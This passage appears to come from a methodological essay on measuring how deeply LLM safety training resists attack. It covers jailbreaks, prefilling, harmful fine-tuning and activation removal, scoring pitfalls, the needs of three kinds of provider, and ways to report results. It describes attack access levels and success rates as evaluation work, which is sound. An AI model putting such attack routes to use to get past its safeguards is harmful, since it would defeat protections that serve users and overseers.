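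Repeating a test doesn't fix ceiling effects, where nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* compared models under prefilling because ordinary safety tests barely separated them after safety training. Prefilling restores the differences but also changes what the test measures, so adjusting the strength of the same test is safer.

Scoring can reverse a ranking without any change in the models' answers. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference score called the Resilience Gap:

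gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack.

Across eight open-weight systems, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of about 7.6 points. Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including errors by the automatic judge, failure to understand the altered prompts, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak rather than its content. They also note that a system with a weaker starting score can have a smaller gap. Testers can check for scoring effects by keeping the answers, grading them with several judges, and reporting the unsafe-answer rates with and without attack alongside the gap.

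A model that has lost capability looks safe because it can't do what the attacker wants. Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. If a model also fails harmless tasks of similar difficulty under the same disturbance, its low attack success rate is little evidence about its safety training.

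Once the tester has accounted for the other four explanations, different mechanisms are the likely reason that tests disagree. A developer then has to fix each weakness separately and should keep the scores separate. Several explanations can apply at once. For instance, SEAM and TAR ranked differently under prefilling and removal, but scoring, lost capability and the number of attempts all affected that comparison.

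### What three kinds of provider need

A developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back, so tampering tests are the most relevant. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. A good prefilling score isn't enough, because an attacker who can't use prefilling can fine-tune the model instead. Since fine-tuning on harmful data breaks nearly every model, the developer should also measure how much data and computation the attack requires. Tests of harmless fine-tuning are relevant too, because many users will adapt the model.

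A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights and controls the training procedure, so it can screen customers' data, start training slowly or limit how much training changes the opening tokens of responses. Its tests should use that procedure and data like its customers', since a depth score for the original model doesn't reflect these safeguards. Customers can't edit activations, so the removal test is mostly useful for diagnosis. The company should still run jailbreaks on the fine-tuned models, because customers and their users can send them text.

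For a chat service, the main risk comes from text attacks on the whole system, including its filters and standing instructions. Prefilling matters only if the service lets users write the beginning of an answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and eight leading commercial ones, and warns about services that offer prefilling or plain text completion.

In the toy model, the safer choice depends on whether the provider allows prefilling. Without prefilling, the provider should choose model A, which gives harmful answers 0.9% of the time, compared with 8% for model B. If a share p of harmful requests come with a prefill, the rates in percent are 0.9 + 89.1p for A and 8 + 32p for B, so B is safer once p exceeds about 12%. An attacker who discovers that prefilling works on A will use it every time, so p could rise quickly.

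Any of these providers will also need to repeat its tests when the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below its earlier level after a minor update. The study also separates how often a model refuses from how hard it is to break once it engages with a request, much as the toy model separates e from r.

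### Profile, worst case or average

An average across tests is easy to compare and less affected by noise than a single result. If depth is one factor and the tests measure it about equally well, the average is also a good estimate of it, because the parts specific to each test tend to cancel out. If depth is several properties, the average depends on how many tests of each the researcher included. Adding five more text attacks, for example, would give the fine-tuning results less weight without a good reason.

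An average attack success rate can also hide serious weaknesses, although how much it hides varies by model. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo at least half the time, so its high average is representative. But gpt-oss-120b had a low average even though at least one attack usually worked against it. Training can create such weaknesses too. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that safety training reduced the computation needed to get harmful answers about privacy, fraud and hacking.

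The worst case suits a setting where attackers can choose their method. Che and colleagues compare it to designing structures for loads several times greater than expected. But the worst case depends on which attacks the tester tried, so a more thorough tester will make the same model look worse. Random error also biases it upward. If five attacks are equally effective and each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of the five will be nearly 5 points too high on average.

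A profile gives the result of each test separately. Ulurmak and Kurban favour something similar for safety in general, with capability, robustness and disclosure reported as separate kinds of evidence. A profile is useful under all four hypotheses, since readers can calculate an average or find the worst result themselves. But it leaves the weighing to readers, many of whom will look for a single number anyway. Developers can also choose which tests to include, and a long list of good scores can distract readers from a missing one.

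A reasonable compromise is a profile that gives the worst case for each level of attacker access. A developer might report attack success rates of 30% for text attacks, 60% when attackers can also prefill and 90% when they can fine-tune. Extra access can only help an attacker, so the true rates can't fall from one level to the next. If the measured rates fall by more than noise would explain, the tester has missed a stronger attack.
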